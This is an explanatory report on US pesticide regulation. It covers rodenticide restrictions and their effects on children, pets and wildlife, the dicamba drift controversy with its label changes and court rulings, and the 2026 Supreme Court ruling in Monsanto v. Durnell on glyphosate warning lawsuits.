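The switch to bromethalin has done little visible harm to children. Recore and Evans describe a study by Feldman and colleagues of 2,157 young children who were exposed to it between 2008 and 2017 and whose outcomes were known. None died or had major effects. Six had moderate effects and 72 had minor ones.

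The evidence for pets is more worrying. A California laboratory network received 59 suspected bromethalin cases from 2010 to 2016 and 164 in the next seven years, according to *Bromethalin Exposure in Dogs and Cats*. Some of the increase could be due to vets' greater awareness of the poison. But the MSD Veterinary Manual's *Overview of Rodenticide Poisoning in Animals* also reports that, in calls to a national pet poison helpline, bromethalin cases rose and anticoagulant cases fell between 2009 and 2025.

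### Poison in wildlife

The rules have had no such visible success with wildlife. *Spatiotemporal patterns of anticoagulant rodenticide exposure in bobcats* reports anticoagulants in 59% of bobcats sampled in four northeastern states between 2013 and 2024. The detection rate rose by 25% a year, even though d-CON's second-generation baits left the market during that period.

Eagles and owls carry the poisons too. *Anticoagulant rodenticide exposure and toxicosis in bald eagles* reports residues in 109 of 133 eagles tested between 2014 and 2018. Anticoagulants had killed 12 of the 303 eagles the laboratory examined in all. These studies used animals that happened to reach researchers, often dead, so the percentages may not apply to wild populations. They also lack a comparable measurement from before 2008, and exposure might have risen even more without the rules.

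*Anthropogenic threats to owls* reports anticoagulants in 27 of 53 Texas owls studied from 2020 to 2022. Brodifacoum, a second-generation poison that companies could no longer sell for household use, was found in 19 birds, while diphacinone, which households could still buy, was found in three. Some of the brodifacoum may have come from old household stock, but several years after the ban, the more likely source is professional and farm use, which the 2008 decision left largely in place. Limits on amateur use in Europe have had similarly disappointing results. *Significant Turning Point* reports that brodifacoum in birds of prey in the Canary Islands increased despite a 2018 restriction on the strength of baits sold to amateurs.

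### Restricted use returns

In November 2022, as part of its registration review, EPA revived the idea it had dropped in 2008 and proposed making all second-generation anticoagulants, zinc phosphide and strychnine restricted-use pesticides. According to EPA's *Rodent Control Pesticide Safety Review*, the other rodent poisons would also be restricted in packages larger than one pound. Households could still buy small packages of most of these, but no longer in refillable stations. Farmers would need a certificate, or a certified supervisor, to use the eight-pound buckets.

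CDC supported the proposal and expected restricted use to prevent more accidental exposures among children. It already advised leaving rodent control during a plague outbreak to professionals. Certification would probably do less for wildlife if pest controllers are a major source of the poison, because a certified applicator could keep using the same bait. To protect wildlife more directly, the proposal would also require users to search for carcasses after treatment and dispose of them, and would ban scattering certain baits across lawns, parks and golf courses. In November 2025, three years after publishing these measures, EPA still listed them as proposals.

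In July 2014, California began allowing only certified applicators to buy several of the d-CON products, nine months before Reckitt stopped shipping them nationwide. A state law passed in 2020 banned most uses of second-generation anticoagulants, even by professionals, with exceptions for farming and public health. The legislature has since extended the ban to first-generation anticoagulants.

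## Dicamba: tightening the label after crop damage

Dicamba is a weedkiller that can travel out of a treated field and injure neighboring crops, so much of the harm falls on people who never chose to use it. For decades growers sprayed it mainly before planting. In 2016 EPA let them spray it over the growing plants of new soybean and cotton varieties genetically engineered to tolerate it. Within a year, farmers with ordinary soybeans were reporting damage in two dozen states. EPA has since tightened the label four times. Courts struck down EPA's approvals in 2020 and 2024, and in February 2026 the agency approved spraying over the tolerant crops for two more seasons.

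### How dicamba leaves the field

Writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, Judge Fletcher (2020) explained the science and much of the history of dicamba in *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. Dicamba imitates auxin, a plant hormone, and causes abnormal growth that eventually kills the plant. Corn and wheat tolerate it naturally, but soybeans, tomatoes, grapes, oaks and many other broadleaf plants do not. Even a small dose can make their leaves curl into cups.

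Wind can carry dicamba droplets away during spraying. In a temperature inversion, when warm air lies over cooler air near the ground, fine droplets and vapour can hang in a concentrated layer until a light wind moves them. Dicamba can also evaporate hours or days after it lands, especially in hot weather, and drift a mile or more.

Growers wanted a new weedkiller because many weeds had become resistant to glyphosate, which Monsanto sold alongside crops engineered to survive it. One of these weeds, Palmer amaranth, can grow three inches a day, according to EPA's *Registration of Dicamba for Use on Dicamba-Tolerant Crops*. Monsanto began selling dicamba-tolerant seed for the 2016 season, before EPA had approved any dicamba product for spraying over the growing crop. Some farmers illegally sprayed older dicamba products.

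In late 2016 EPA granted two-year conditional registrations to dicamba products from Monsanto, DuPont and BASF that evaporated less than older versions. It expected the label restrictions to "eliminate any offsite exposures". The evidence included Monsanto's own tests on two fields, of 3.4 and 9.6 acres. Monsanto had not made its product available to independent researchers.

### Complaints and damaged acres

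The 2017 and 2018 figures below come from Fletcher's opinion. The 2021 figure comes from an EPA report cited in Michigan Public's *A potent weedkiller can drift for miles, killing crops and trees* (2026).

| Season | Acres planted with tolerant seed | Complaints to state agencies | Estimated soybean acres damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 million | 2,708 | 3.6 million, in 24 states |
| 2018 | 56 million | About 1,400 | 1.1 million by mid-July, in 18 states |
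| 2021 | – | – | More than 1 million |

The 2017 estimate is about 4% of all US soybean acreage. The table exaggerates the improvement in 2018, because that year's estimate runs only to mid-July and leaves out 16 of the states where farmers could use the products. The mid-July estimate for 2017 was 2.5 million acres. University weed scientists made the estimates for both years. They counted an acre as damaged if its plants showed symptoms, though some of those plants may recover without losing much yield.

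Most dicamba damage goes unreported. Most field agronomists at Iowa State University said that farmers had contacted the state in fewer than a quarter of the cases the agronomists knew of, and an Indiana official estimated that only one affected farmer in ten filed a complaint. Many farmers are reluctant to report a neighbour. An Iowa fruit specialist told Michigan Public that a state investigation can take a week to begin, by which time the dicamba may be undetectable.

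Monsanto argued that some people who complained had blamed the wrong product. It evaluated 450 telephone calls from 2018 and said evaporation of its product could have caused the damage in only eight cases. It suspected older dicamba sprayed on nearby corn, and thought publicity had made farmers notice injuries that had been occurring for years. Publicity probably did prompt some reports. But farmers had sprayed dicamba on corn for decades with few complaints, and had been spraying less of their corn with it. In 16 states, complaints about drift from any herbicide rose from just under 1,000 a year in 2013–2015 to more than 3,000 in 2017.

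### Five versions of the label

The 2017 season alarmed EPA officials. Rick Keigwin, who ran the agency's pesticide office, told a meeting that "2018 cannot look like 2017". Monsanto proposed a stricter label, and EPA adopted it without a new risk assessment. The products also became restricted-use pesticides. EPA tightened the label again when it renewed the registrations on 31 October 2018, and twice more after courts struck down the registrations.

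| Limit | 2017 | 2018 | 2019–2020 | 2021–2024 | 2026–2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | At most 15 mph | 3–10 mph | 3–10 mph | 3–10 mph | 3–10 mph |
| Time of day | No set hours | Sunrise to sunset | 1 hour after sunrise to 2 hours before sunset | Same as 2019–2020 | Same as 2019–2020 |
| Temperature | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit | No spraying at 95°F or above; partial limit from 85°F |
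| Downwind buffer | 110 ft | 110 ft | 110 ft, plus 57 ft on all sides in some counties | 240 ft | 240 ft |
| Last date for soybeans | No date | No date | 45 days after planting | 30 June | No federal date |
| Additive to reduce evaporation | Not required | Not required | Not required | 20 oz per acre | 40 oz per acre |
| Who may spray | No certificate needed | Certified applicators and people they supervise | Certified applicators only | Certified applicators only | Certified applicators only |

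Every version of the label also banned spraying during temperature inversions and when rain was likely soon. From 2018, applicators had to take a course on dicamba. Indiana's mandatory training was extensive, but the Office of Indiana State Chemist (OISC), the state's pesticide regulator, reported more dicamba complaints in 2018 than in 2017.

### One farm's legal hours in June

Each new limit left less time to spray. Scientists at Purdue University calculated how much time remained by applying the rules to weather records from the university's research farm near West Lafayette, Indiana. OISC's *2018 Indiana Required Training for Users of Engenia, FeXapan and Xtendimax* (2018) presents their results for June 2017.

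Under the 2017 label, spraying was legal at the farm for 184 of the 720 hours in June. In the same weather, the 2018 label would have allowed 44 hours, spread over 13 days, only two of which had eight or more legal hours. Wind was the main obstacle, because gusts exceeded 10 mph during 72% of the time between sunrise and sunset.

Rain and wet ground ruled out spraying from 13 to 20 June under either label. A farmer who missed the two legal hours on 12 June had to wait until 21 June, by which time two-inch weeds could easily have grown past four inches, the maximum height at which the label allows spraying.

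June 2017 was not unusually short of legal spraying hours. The 2018 label would have allowed an average of 55 hours each June from 2013 to 2017, with a low of 35. Fletcher cites another Purdue calculation of 47 legal hours in June 2018. The shorter daily spraying window introduced for 2019 would have cut the June total to 39, according to Purdue Extension's *Dicamba Use in Soybean*.

These totals depend on their assumptions. *How Often Could Growers Legally Spray Dicamba in 2017?* (Unglesbee, 2017) reported an earlier Purdue count of 334 hours for the same site and month under the 2017 label. That count probably differs because it included hours of darkness. None of the counts excludes hours when spraying was banned because the wind was blowing towards a sensitive crop.

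Whether 44 hours is enough depends on who is spraying. Ohio State University Extension's *The difficulty in legally applying dicamba* estimates that a large sprayer covers about 170 acres an hour. At that rate, spraying 1,000 acres of soybeans takes about six hours, so a farmer with such a sprayer could comply in most years if the legal hours came while the weeds were short. A contractor with dozens of customers might not have enough time. Bill Johnson, one of the Purdue scientists, told Unglesbee that farmers and contractors did not have enough sprayers or operators to treat all the acres that needed spraying within such short windows.

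The label left no time when some fields could legally be sprayed. A Kentucky grower wrote to EPA about a field of dicamba-tolerant soybeans with sensitive crops on every side. He could not spray in calm air because the label required a wind of at least 3 mph, and any wind would blow towards one of the neighbouring crops.

### Damage without a violation

A dicamba user can follow the label and still damage a neighbour's crop, unlike the men who sprayed methyl parathion in kitchens, who caused harm by violating the label. The dicamba rules mainly control conditions during spraying, but the chemical can evaporate afterwards. Field research in four states found that dicamba kept escaping from treated areas for at least three days, according to the Weed Science Society of America (WSSA, 2018). In June 2017, the airport in Dayton, Ohio, had 12 days with at least two hours when spraying was legal.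 After seven of those days, the wind changed direction within two days. A farmer who had checked that the wind was blowing away from a vineyard could therefore have injured the grapes two days later.

Mandy Bish, a weed scientist at the University of Missouri, compared fields where dicamba had stayed in place with fields where it had moved without any apparent violation. DTN's *Dicamba Know-How* (2020) reports that her team found dicamba was more likely to escape from acidic soil. None of the label limits described above addresses soil acidity.

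Misuse was also common. Indiana investigators found violations in 93% of the state's 132 dicamba cases from 2017. The most common violation, found in 71% of cases, was failing to check a website before spraying, which may not have affected where the dicamba went. But in 46% of cases the applicator sprayed while the wind was blowing towards a sensitive crop, which could have caused the damage directly. In 74% of cases, the investigators could not determine how the dicamba travelled.

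It is hard to say how much damage better compliance would prevent, because it is so often unclear how the dicamba reached the crop. Purdue Weed Science found that many fields, some larger than 100 acres, had the same symptoms from one side to the other. Droplets from a neighbouring sprayer would normally do more damage near the boundary, so this pattern suggests vapour or an inversion, though it does not prove either.

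The cause also affects who pays. If the applicator broke the label, the state can penalise them, but that does not compensate the neighbour. If nobody broke it, there is no misuse offence, and the neighbour must sue or bear the loss. In 2020 a jury awarded $15 million in damages to the owners of Missouri's largest peach farm, who said drifting dicamba had destroyed their crops. The jury held Monsanto and BASF, not the farmers who had sprayed, liable for negligent design and failure to warn. In 2018, Indiana's training course had told applicators that the label was written to put all the liability on them.

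### What the Ninth Circuit said EPA had ignored

Environmental and farm groups challenged the 2016 approval, but it expired before the court could rule, and they then challenged the 2018 renewal. To extend the conditional registrations, EPA had to find that doing so would not significantly increase the risk of unreasonable adverse effects. On 3 June 2020 the Ninth Circuit held that the evidence did not support this finding.

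The court accepted both benefits EPA had claimed. Dicamba gave growers another way to kill difficult weeds, and using it could slow the spread of resistance to other weedkillers. EPA had declined to find that dicamba protected yields better than other weed control programmes.

The court objected to how EPA had assessed dicamba's risks. EPA had used Monsanto's forecast of 40 million acres of dicamba-tolerant soybeans for 2018, although the season was over and the true figure may have been 50 million. It had treated damage as equally likely to be over-reported or under-reported, although its only support for over-reporting was Monsanto's paper. It had also declined to estimate the damage, although one of its officials had publicly used the figure of 3.6 million acres.

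EPA had also left out three risks. One was that users would likely not follow the label. The 2018 label was 40 pages long, and Fletcher wrote that earlier versions had been "difficult if not impossible to follow for even conscientious users". EPA had relied on the label's restrictions to keep dicamba from drifting off the fields where it was sprayed, without considering whether farmers could follow them.

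The evidence on compliance was more mixed than that phrase suggests. When the Illinois Fertilizer and Chemical Association surveyed its members in 2018, about 66% of respondents said their operators had been able to follow the label effectively, 28% said they had most of the time, and 6% said no. Commercial applicators had a reason to report compliance, since reporting otherwise meant admitting violations. The court faulted EPA for approving an even stricter label without addressing the evidence that users had difficulty complying, so it did not have to decide how many had broken the rules. By the same logic, a regulator should check that ordinary users can follow an AI model's usage rules before relying on those rules to approve it, though no source here applies the ruling to AI.

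The second cost EPA omitted was economic. Some farmers bought dicamba-tolerant seed only to protect themselves from their neighbours' spraying, and seed company executives told EPA that they were losing customers this way. By 2018 about half of US soybeans carried Monsanto's trait, and the court saw a substantial risk of a monopoly or near-monopoly. Sales are also harder to use as evidence of the product's benefits, because some of the demand came from the harm it caused.

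The third was social. Farmers and homeowners described neighbours who denied responsibility or stopped helping each other, and in 2016 an Arkansas farmer was shot dead in an argument over dicamba damage. FIFRA requires EPA to consider social costs, and the court faulted the agency for not considering them at all. The court did not tell EPA how to put a price on them, which is hard to do.

EPA and Monsanto asked the court to leave the registrations in force even if it found errors, because growers had already bought seed and weedkiller for the season. The court refused. It acknowledged that the growers were in difficulty "through no fault of their own", but considered the flaws so serious that EPA was unlikely to adopt the same rule again.

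### The 2024 ruling and stocks already sold

EPA approved dicamba again less than five months later, on 27 October 2020, with a stricter label. This time it issued five-year unconditional registrations. The same groups, joined by others in some of their filings, challenged the approval in a federal court in Arizona.

In *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona ruled against EPA on procedural grounds. FIFRA requires EPA to publish an application for a new use and invite comments, and the agency had skipped this step. According to National Law Review, the court weighed the seriousness of EPA's errors against the disruption to growers, then struck down the dicamba registrations on 6 February 2024.

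Growers stressed the cost of losing dicamba. According to court documents quoted in DTN's *Court Vacates Dicamba Registrations* (2024), resistant weeds cost US farming more than $2 billion, and weeds could reduce soybean yields by 52%. These figures measure the harm from weeds, not how much dicamba adds to other methods of control. Indiana's training course for farmers taught that soybean growers had alternatives in many cases.

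Neither ruling immediately stopped farmers from spraying. When a pesticide loses its registration, EPA can issue an existing-stocks order that sets terms for selling or using stock already in the supply chain. The order can require users to keep following the old label, which matters because the misuse offence covers only registered products. Five days after the Ninth Circuit's decision, EPA allowed farmers who had already bought dicamba to use it during the 2020 season. On 14 February 2024 it again allowed farmers to use existing stocks, provided they were packaged before the Arizona ruling, according to Law360's *Center for Biological Diversity et al v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*.

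These orders protected growers who had planned their season around a lawful product, but they left neighbours exposed for longer. 2025 was the only season between 2017 and 2026 in which nobody could lawfully spray dicamba over tolerant soybeans or cotton. The court cases also took so long that farmers used the products for three full seasons under the 2020 registrations before the Arizona court struck those registrations down.

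### Tighter limits from the states

Some states used their power to restrict dicamba more tightly than EPA did. Fletcher's opinion compares three states' complaints in 2017 and 2018:

| State | Extra limits in 2018 | Complaints in 2017 | Complaints in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | No spraying after 20 June, or on days above 85°F | 250 | 29 |
| Arkansas | No spraying from 16 April to 31 October | 986 | 200 |
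| Illinois | None | 245 | 330 |

Arkansas and Minnesota together had about 1,000 fewer complaints, roughly three-quarters of the national decline. Because all three states had the same new federal label, this is some of the best evidence that cut-off dates and heat limits work. But it compares only three states, and differences in weather or planting could explain part of the result. The 200 complaints in Arkansas suggest that some people kept spraying illegally or that dicamba came from other uses.

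States had often added such limits through FIFRA's registrations for special local needs. In 2020 EPA said states could no longer use these registrations to make the federal label stricter and would have to use their own laws. The Illinois Department of Agriculture's *State-Specific Restrictions for Dicamba on Soybeans in 2022* (2021) proposed to keep the previous season's limits under state law. In 2022 and 2023, EPA also approved extra limits for five Midwestern states at the manufacturers' request.

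*Some States Impose Tighter Restrictions on OTT Dicamba Herbicides* (Jenkins, 2026) lists tighter limits in the same five states for 2026. Indiana's cut-off for spraying is 12 June and South Dakota's is 30 June. Iowa stops soybean spraying on 12 June or at an early growth stage, whichever comes first. Minnesota's cut-off is 12 June in the south and 30 June in the north, and the state bans spraying above 85°F. Illinois has the same temperature limit and a cut-off of 20 June. A state must also approve a product before anyone can sell it there. By 1 March, 24 of the 34 states on the federal label had approved Stryax, the new name for Monsanto's original product, which Bayer now owns.

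### Back in the fields in 2026

On 6 February 2026, exactly two years after the Arizona ruling, EPA registered Bayer's Stryax, BASF's Engenia and Syngenta's Tavium for the 2026 and 2027 growing seasons. It had proposed unconditional registrations the previous summer, this time with a public comment period, but the final registrations are conditional and expire on 6 February 2028, as the National Agricultural Law Center explains.

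The new label halves the maximum amount of dicamba to one pound per acre a year, in no more than two applications. It bans spraying when the forecast reaches 95°F. Between 85°F and 95°F, growers may treat only half of their untreated acres in a county and must wait at least two days before treating the rest. The label also requires measures against runoff, such as planting cover crops, and a 240-foot buffer, which growers can reduce by using hooded sprayers or certain other equipment.

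EPA calls these the strongest protections in its history, but the label drops the national cut-off date, so farmers can spray later in the summer, when hot weather is more common. The label is also less strict on heat than Minnesota's 2018 rules, which banned all spraying above 85°F. Sources disagree on whether a growth-stage limit remains. Jenkins reports none, while *Dicamba Update* (McEowen, 2026) says farmers must stop spraying soybeans after the plants begin to bloom.

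EPA now acknowledges that drift has damaged farms and wildlife and caused conflict between neighbours. It found that dicamba poses no unreasonable risk "when applied according to label directions". That condition is open to the Ninth Circuit's earlier criticism, because the label keeps the wind and time-of-day limits that left so few legal hours for spraying, and adds limits on heat and more complicated record-keeping. Growers have raised a similar concern. Cotton Grower's *EPA Announces Reapproval of Dicamba Products* reports that the National Cotton Council welcomed the decision but said it supported requirements that are "workable in the field".

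Critics also object to how EPA chose the restrictions. Records described in Center for Biological Diversity's *Documents* (2026) show that the agency offered Bayer several options for limiting evaporation and runoff, and that the final rules closely resembled those the company picked in May 2025. EPA routinely negotiates labels with applicants, as it did for isocycloseram, but the neighbours who bear the risk could comment only after EPA published its proposal. On 17 September the Center sued for more records about the decision.

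The approval came too late to change many Midwestern farmers' plans for 2026, because they had already chosen their seed. Weed scientists told Michigan Public they expected little extra spraying in the Midwest but a good deal in the South, where many growers had kept planting dicamba-tolerant varieties. In July a vegetable farm in Urbana, Illinois, reported dicamba damage to its tomatoes, according to IPM Newsroom's *Pesticides can drift for miles, injuring plants. That can hurt farmers’ bottom-line*. The article does not identify the source of the dicamba, which is also used on corn and lawns.

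EPA plans to decide after the 2027 season whether to continue, change or end the approval, based partly on reported damage. The federal government does not compile an annual total, and past complaints have missed much of the damage. A fall in complaints would be weak evidence that the new label works, unless EPA also surveys fields or measures dicamba in the air.

The courts may act first. Environmental and farm groups filed a new challenge in the Ninth Circuit on 20 February 2026, and the court set May and June deadlines for the opening briefs. In mid-September, the Center for Biological Diversity still listed only the 2020 and 2024 rulings against dicamba. If the case takes as long as the challenge to the 2016 approval, the registrations could expire before the court rules.

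## Glyphosate: how an approved label limits lawsuits

People who fall ill after using a pesticide can sue its maker, often by arguing that the label should have warned them. But EPA has approved that label, and the maker generally can't change it without the agency's permission. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 on 25 June 2026 that a state jury may not hold the maker liable for omitting a cancer warning that EPA did not require.

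### Twenty years of Roundup

Monsanto introduced the weedkiller Roundup in 1974. Its active ingredient, glyphosate, became the most widely used herbicide in the world. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018 and inherited its lawsuits.

John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued Monsanto in a Missouri court in 2019. A jury found that the label should have carried a cancer warning and awarded him $1.25 million. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the verdict because, in its view, state law and FIFRA both require a maker to warn users adequately. Nearly all the other courts that had considered this point in Roundup cases agreed, but in 2024 one federal appeals court ruled for Monsanto. The Supreme Court took Durnell's case to resolve the disagreement.

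The justices had to decide whether FIFRA preempts the claim, meaning that federal law displaces the state law the claim is based on. They did not have to decide whether glyphosate causes cancer.

### Why EPA and the UN's cancer agency disagree

EPA classified glyphosate as unlikely to cause cancer in 1991 and has repeated that conclusion several times. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree. But in 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic". Bayer calls this classification an outlier based on flawed methods (Knauth 2026, *Bayer wins Roundup weedkiller cancer trial while awaiting settlement ruling*).

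IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while EPA has to judge the risk from the exposures it expects. A gardener's risk could therefore be very small even if IARC is right. IARC relies on publicly available research, while EPA also considers unpublished studies that companies submit for registration. The agencies also interpret some of the same studies differently.

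EPA reaffirmed its view in 2020, but a federal appeals court vacated that decision in 2022. The agency has been working on a new review and expected to finish it by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Bayer Faces Trial Test of Remaining Roundup Claims After Supreme Court Win* (2026).

### The majority's argument

Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote the majority opinion. Its argument has six premises and a conclusion:

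1. FIFRA forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" those required under the Act.
2. A duty that juries enforce by awarding damages counts as a state requirement. Durnell accepted this.
3. Before registering a pesticide, EPA must determine that its label includes every necessary warning and nothing false or misleading.
4. The maker must then use that label until EPA approves or requires a change, so the approved label is itself a requirement under the Act.
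5. EPA approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning.
6. Durnell's claim would require Monsanto to add one.
7. The claim would therefore impose a labeling requirement that differs from the federal one, and FIFRA preempts it.

The fourth premise is the most contested. FIFRA does not mention cancer warnings for glyphosate, so the majority had to show that EPA's decision about a single product can displace state law. It pointed out that the Act protects requirements imposed "under" it, not only those written into it. It also relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 case about a nearly identical clause for medical devices. The Court held in that case that the Food and Drug Administration's approval of a device created federal requirements that displaced state claims.

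Kavanaugh also argued that it would be unfair for the law to punish a company for doing what the government required. Monsanto would have risked federal penalties if it had added a cancer warning to the label on its own initiative.

### The dissent

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, rejected the fourth premise. In her view, the governing federal requirement is FIFRA's ban on selling misbranded pesticides, including those whose labels lack a necessary warning. The ban still applies after registration. EPA's approval reflects its best judgment that a label complies, which may be mistaken. Missouri law also requires adequate warnings, so a jury enforcing it adds nothing to FIFRA's requirements.

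Jackson accepted that states may not contradict specific federal wording. For example, EPA's regulations require the word "CAUTION" on a pesticide that moderately irritates the skin, so a state could not require "WARNING". But she found no regulation specifying when a label needs a cancer warning or how to word it. She read the regulations on precautionary statements as covering only acute hazards such as poisoning and burns, while the majority read "hazards" to include cancer.

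The dissent's weak point is that the two standards may not match. Under FIFRA, whether a warning is necessary depends partly on the costs and benefits of using the pesticide. A Missouri jury may ignore these, so it could demand a warning that FIFRA does not. Jackson replied that Monsanto had never asked the trial judge to instruct the jury to apply the federal standard. That is a good answer in Durnell's case, and judges in later trials could have dealt with the problem by giving juries that instruction.

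The justices also disagreed about whether Monsanto could have added the warning without EPA's approval. Jackson found at least six cases where EPA had let companies, including a Bayer subsidiary, add cancer warnings for particular states as "minor modifications", which need no prior approval. These cases weaken the fairness argument, because Monsanto may have had more freedom than the majority supposed. They weaken the main argument less, because a warning that EPA allows but does not require still adds to the federal requirements.

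### When registration is no defence

Section 136a(f)(2) of FIFRA seems to favour Durnell. It bars registration from ever being "construed as a defense for the commission of any offense" under the Act. Registration is only "prima facie evidence" that a product complies, which other evidence can rebut.

Jackson argued that an approved label can't be the final statement of what FIFRA requires if a company can use it and still be guilty of misbranding. In her example, EPA approved a label for Monsanto's Roundup in 1999 that did not warn users that the container might leak. The agency then found that the product could leak or spray onto people who followed the directions, and it penalised Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide. In 2009 it penalised Ecolab over three products that failed to kill bacteria that their approved labels said they killed.

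Kavanaugh read the clause more narrowly, as applying to offences under FIFRA, which EPA prosecutes, and not to state lawsuits. He also thought it was left over from the 1947 Act, under which registration did not show that a product complied. In any case, he said, Monsanto was relying on EPA's specific decision about cancer warnings, not on registration alone.

The majority also found it "highly doubtful" that EPA would accuse a company of misbranding for using its approved label, and the government's lawyer had told the Court that EPA does not bring such cases. The 1999 example suggests that EPA once did, and the majority does not discuss that example. Kavanaugh also argued that the clause would not apply to state lawsuits even if EPA did bring such a case, and the wording supports him. Jackson's broader inference is harder to dismiss, because if EPA can punish a company for using an approved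 label, the approval did not settle what the Act required.

### Two readings of *Bates*

The Supreme Court had interpreted FIFRA's preemption clause only once before, in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* (2005). In that case, 29 Texas farmers claimed that a new weedkiller called Strongarm had damaged their peanut crops. The label recommended it "in all areas where peanuts are grown", but the farmers said it stunted peanuts in certain soils and that the company should have warned them. The Court held that FIFRA allows a state labeling duty that is equivalent to the Act's own ban on misbranding, and it sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether the farmers' claims met that test. The decision sharply narrowed preemption and rejected the approach that most federal appeals courts had taken (FindLaw, *Supreme Court Limits FIFRA Preemption Defense*).

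The *Durnell* majority emphasized that *Bates* concerned how well a product worked. EPA had waived its review of Strongarm's efficacy, so its approval of the label reflected no decision about efficacy. But EPA does review safety. The majority also cited an example from *Bates*, in which a state could not require "DANGER" on a label where an EPA regulation called for "CAUTION". It treated EPA's approval of an individual label as equivalent to such a regulation.

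Jackson thought this rewrote *Bates*. If approving a label had been enough to preempt a claim, the Court would have had no reason to send the farmers' case back. *Bates* referred to EPA's regulations but did not mention approvals of individual labels, and it discussed the efficacy waiver only in support of an alternative argument. Soon afterwards, the Court also told a lower court to reconsider a safety-warning case in light of *Bates*, which would have been pointless if *Bates* covered only efficacy.

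Jackson's reading fits *Bates* better. Strongarm's maker also had to use its approved label, so the fourth premise alone would have defeated the peanut farmers. The majority avoids this result only by relying on the third premise, that EPA made a decision about the warning in question. A plaintiff harmed by a danger that EPA never examined might therefore argue that no decision displaced state law, although the majority's broad language about "safety claims" would make that difficult. That argument would probably not help the several thousand people suing over paraquat and Parkinson's disease, since EPA has reviewed the possible link.

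The federal government has changed its position on preemption. It supported the pesticide maker in *Bates*, took the opposite view under President Biden, and supported Monsanto in *Durnell*.

Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but wrote separately to question whether FIFRA is constitutional. He doubted that Congress can make it a federal offence for people to misuse a locally bought pesticide in their own backyards. He also argued that the cost of registration protects large companies from smaller competitors. No other justice joined his opinion, but if the Court ever adopted his first point, it would threaten the duties that FIFRA puts on users.

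### Which lawsuits survive

*Durnell* concerned only what a label must include. *Bates* had already held that FIFRA does not preempt claims about defective design, defective manufacture or a broken express warranty, according to LexPlug's *Bates et al. v. Dow Agrosciences LLC*. The table combines the two rulings.

| Claim against the maker | Position after *Durnell* |
|---|---|
| The label lacked a safety warning that EPA had decided was unnecessary | Preempted |
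| The maker left out a warning that EPA required | Probably allowed, because state law would only repeat the federal rule |
| The label misled buyers about how well the product works | Allowed if the state duty is equivalent to FIFRA's ban on misbranding |
| The maker manufactured the product badly or broke an express warranty | Allowed |
| The product's design made it too dangerous to sell | Allowed under *Bates*, but Bayer argues that *Durnell* rules it out |

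The last row matters most because it covers the main route left for people who blame Roundup for their cancer. The majority opinion does not expressly leave other theories of liability open, although The Regulatory Review says it does. The opinion does confirm that a state may ban a pesticide outright, which goes further than the limits several states put on dicamba. This helps plaintiffs, because if a state can stop sales altogether, a jury's finding that a product was too dangerous to sell is hard to describe as a labeling requirement. Bayer could still argue that such claims indirectly contradict EPA's approval, and the Court left open whether FIFRA preempts any claims by implication.

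In the first trial since the ruling, three women who had used Roundup and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma claimed in St. Louis that its design was defective and that Monsanto had been negligent in selling it. The jury unanimously found for Monsanto on 29 October 2026. Such claims can therefore reach a jury, but they may be hard to win. Because Monsanto won, it remains unclear whether an appeals court would have let a verdict for the women stand.

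Other courts are still working out how far *Durnell* reaches. A federal judge in Massachusetts said the ruling did not necessarily end a suit there, as Law360's *Mass. Judge Says Roundup Suit May Survive Justices' Ruling* reports. The Supreme Court sent back a California case in which a man had won $28 million (Law360's *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell*). *Durnell* may also affect claims for damaged crops. The 2020 verdict for the Missouri peach farm rested on negligent design and failure to warn, and a similar farm suing today would probably have to rely on negligent design.

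### Settlement, petition and bills

By mid-2026 Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 Roundup claims for about $11 billion, and some 65,000 others were pending. On 20 November a Missouri judge approved another settlement, which requires Bayer to pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades. It covers people who are already ill and those who later develop non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (Lieb, 2026) reports that average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on age at diagnosis, use of the product and severity of illness. The highest average is about an eighth of what the jury awarded Durnell.

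The same court had given the deal preliminary approval in March, three months before the *Durnell* ruling, so the ruling alone does not explain the low payments. But it made refusing the deal much riskier for patients. Some of their lawyers said the payments were too small, while others said patients might otherwise get nothing. The decision could still be appealed.

On 8 July, less than two weeks after the ruling, an environmental group asked EPA to require cancer warnings on every pesticide whose active ingredient the agency has linked to cancer. Center for Biological Diversity's *Emergency Petition Urges EPA to Add Cancer Warnings to Pesticide Labels* (2026) says EPA had required such warnings on only 69 of 4,919 labels for products containing a "likely" human carcinogen. EPA's press office said only that it would "evaluate the incoming petition", according to Heller's *EPA pressed to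 require cancer warnings on pesticides* (2026).

Before the ruling, some members of Congress proposed writing a clearer ban on these lawsuits into federal law. Others introduced bills to let glyphosate users sue under federal law and to block an order from President Trump encouraging the herbicide's production. Immediately after the ruling, Chellie Pingree, a Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a bill to overturn it. In July, the law professor Michael Herz predicted in The Regulatory Review that their bill would not advance, though he thought Congress should act eventually.

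### One national label or many juries

One argument for preemption is that companies sell the same product in 50 states. If juries could decide which warnings were necessary, a label that satisfied one jury might not satisfy the next. Roundup juries have disagreed. Before the October trial, Bayer said it had secured favourable outcomes in 17 of the last 25 trials, according to Claims Journal's *Bayer Wins Roundup Trial as Settlement Decision Looms* (2026). About a dozen juries had found that Roundup caused the plaintiffs' cancer. Another argument is that extra warnings lengthen labels that, like dicamba's, may already be hard to follow.

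However, a damages award does not order a company to change its label. Monsanto paid billions of dollars while Roundup's label still carried no cancer warning anywhere in the country. In practice, the lawsuits worked more like a charge on sales than a set of conflicting labeling requirements.

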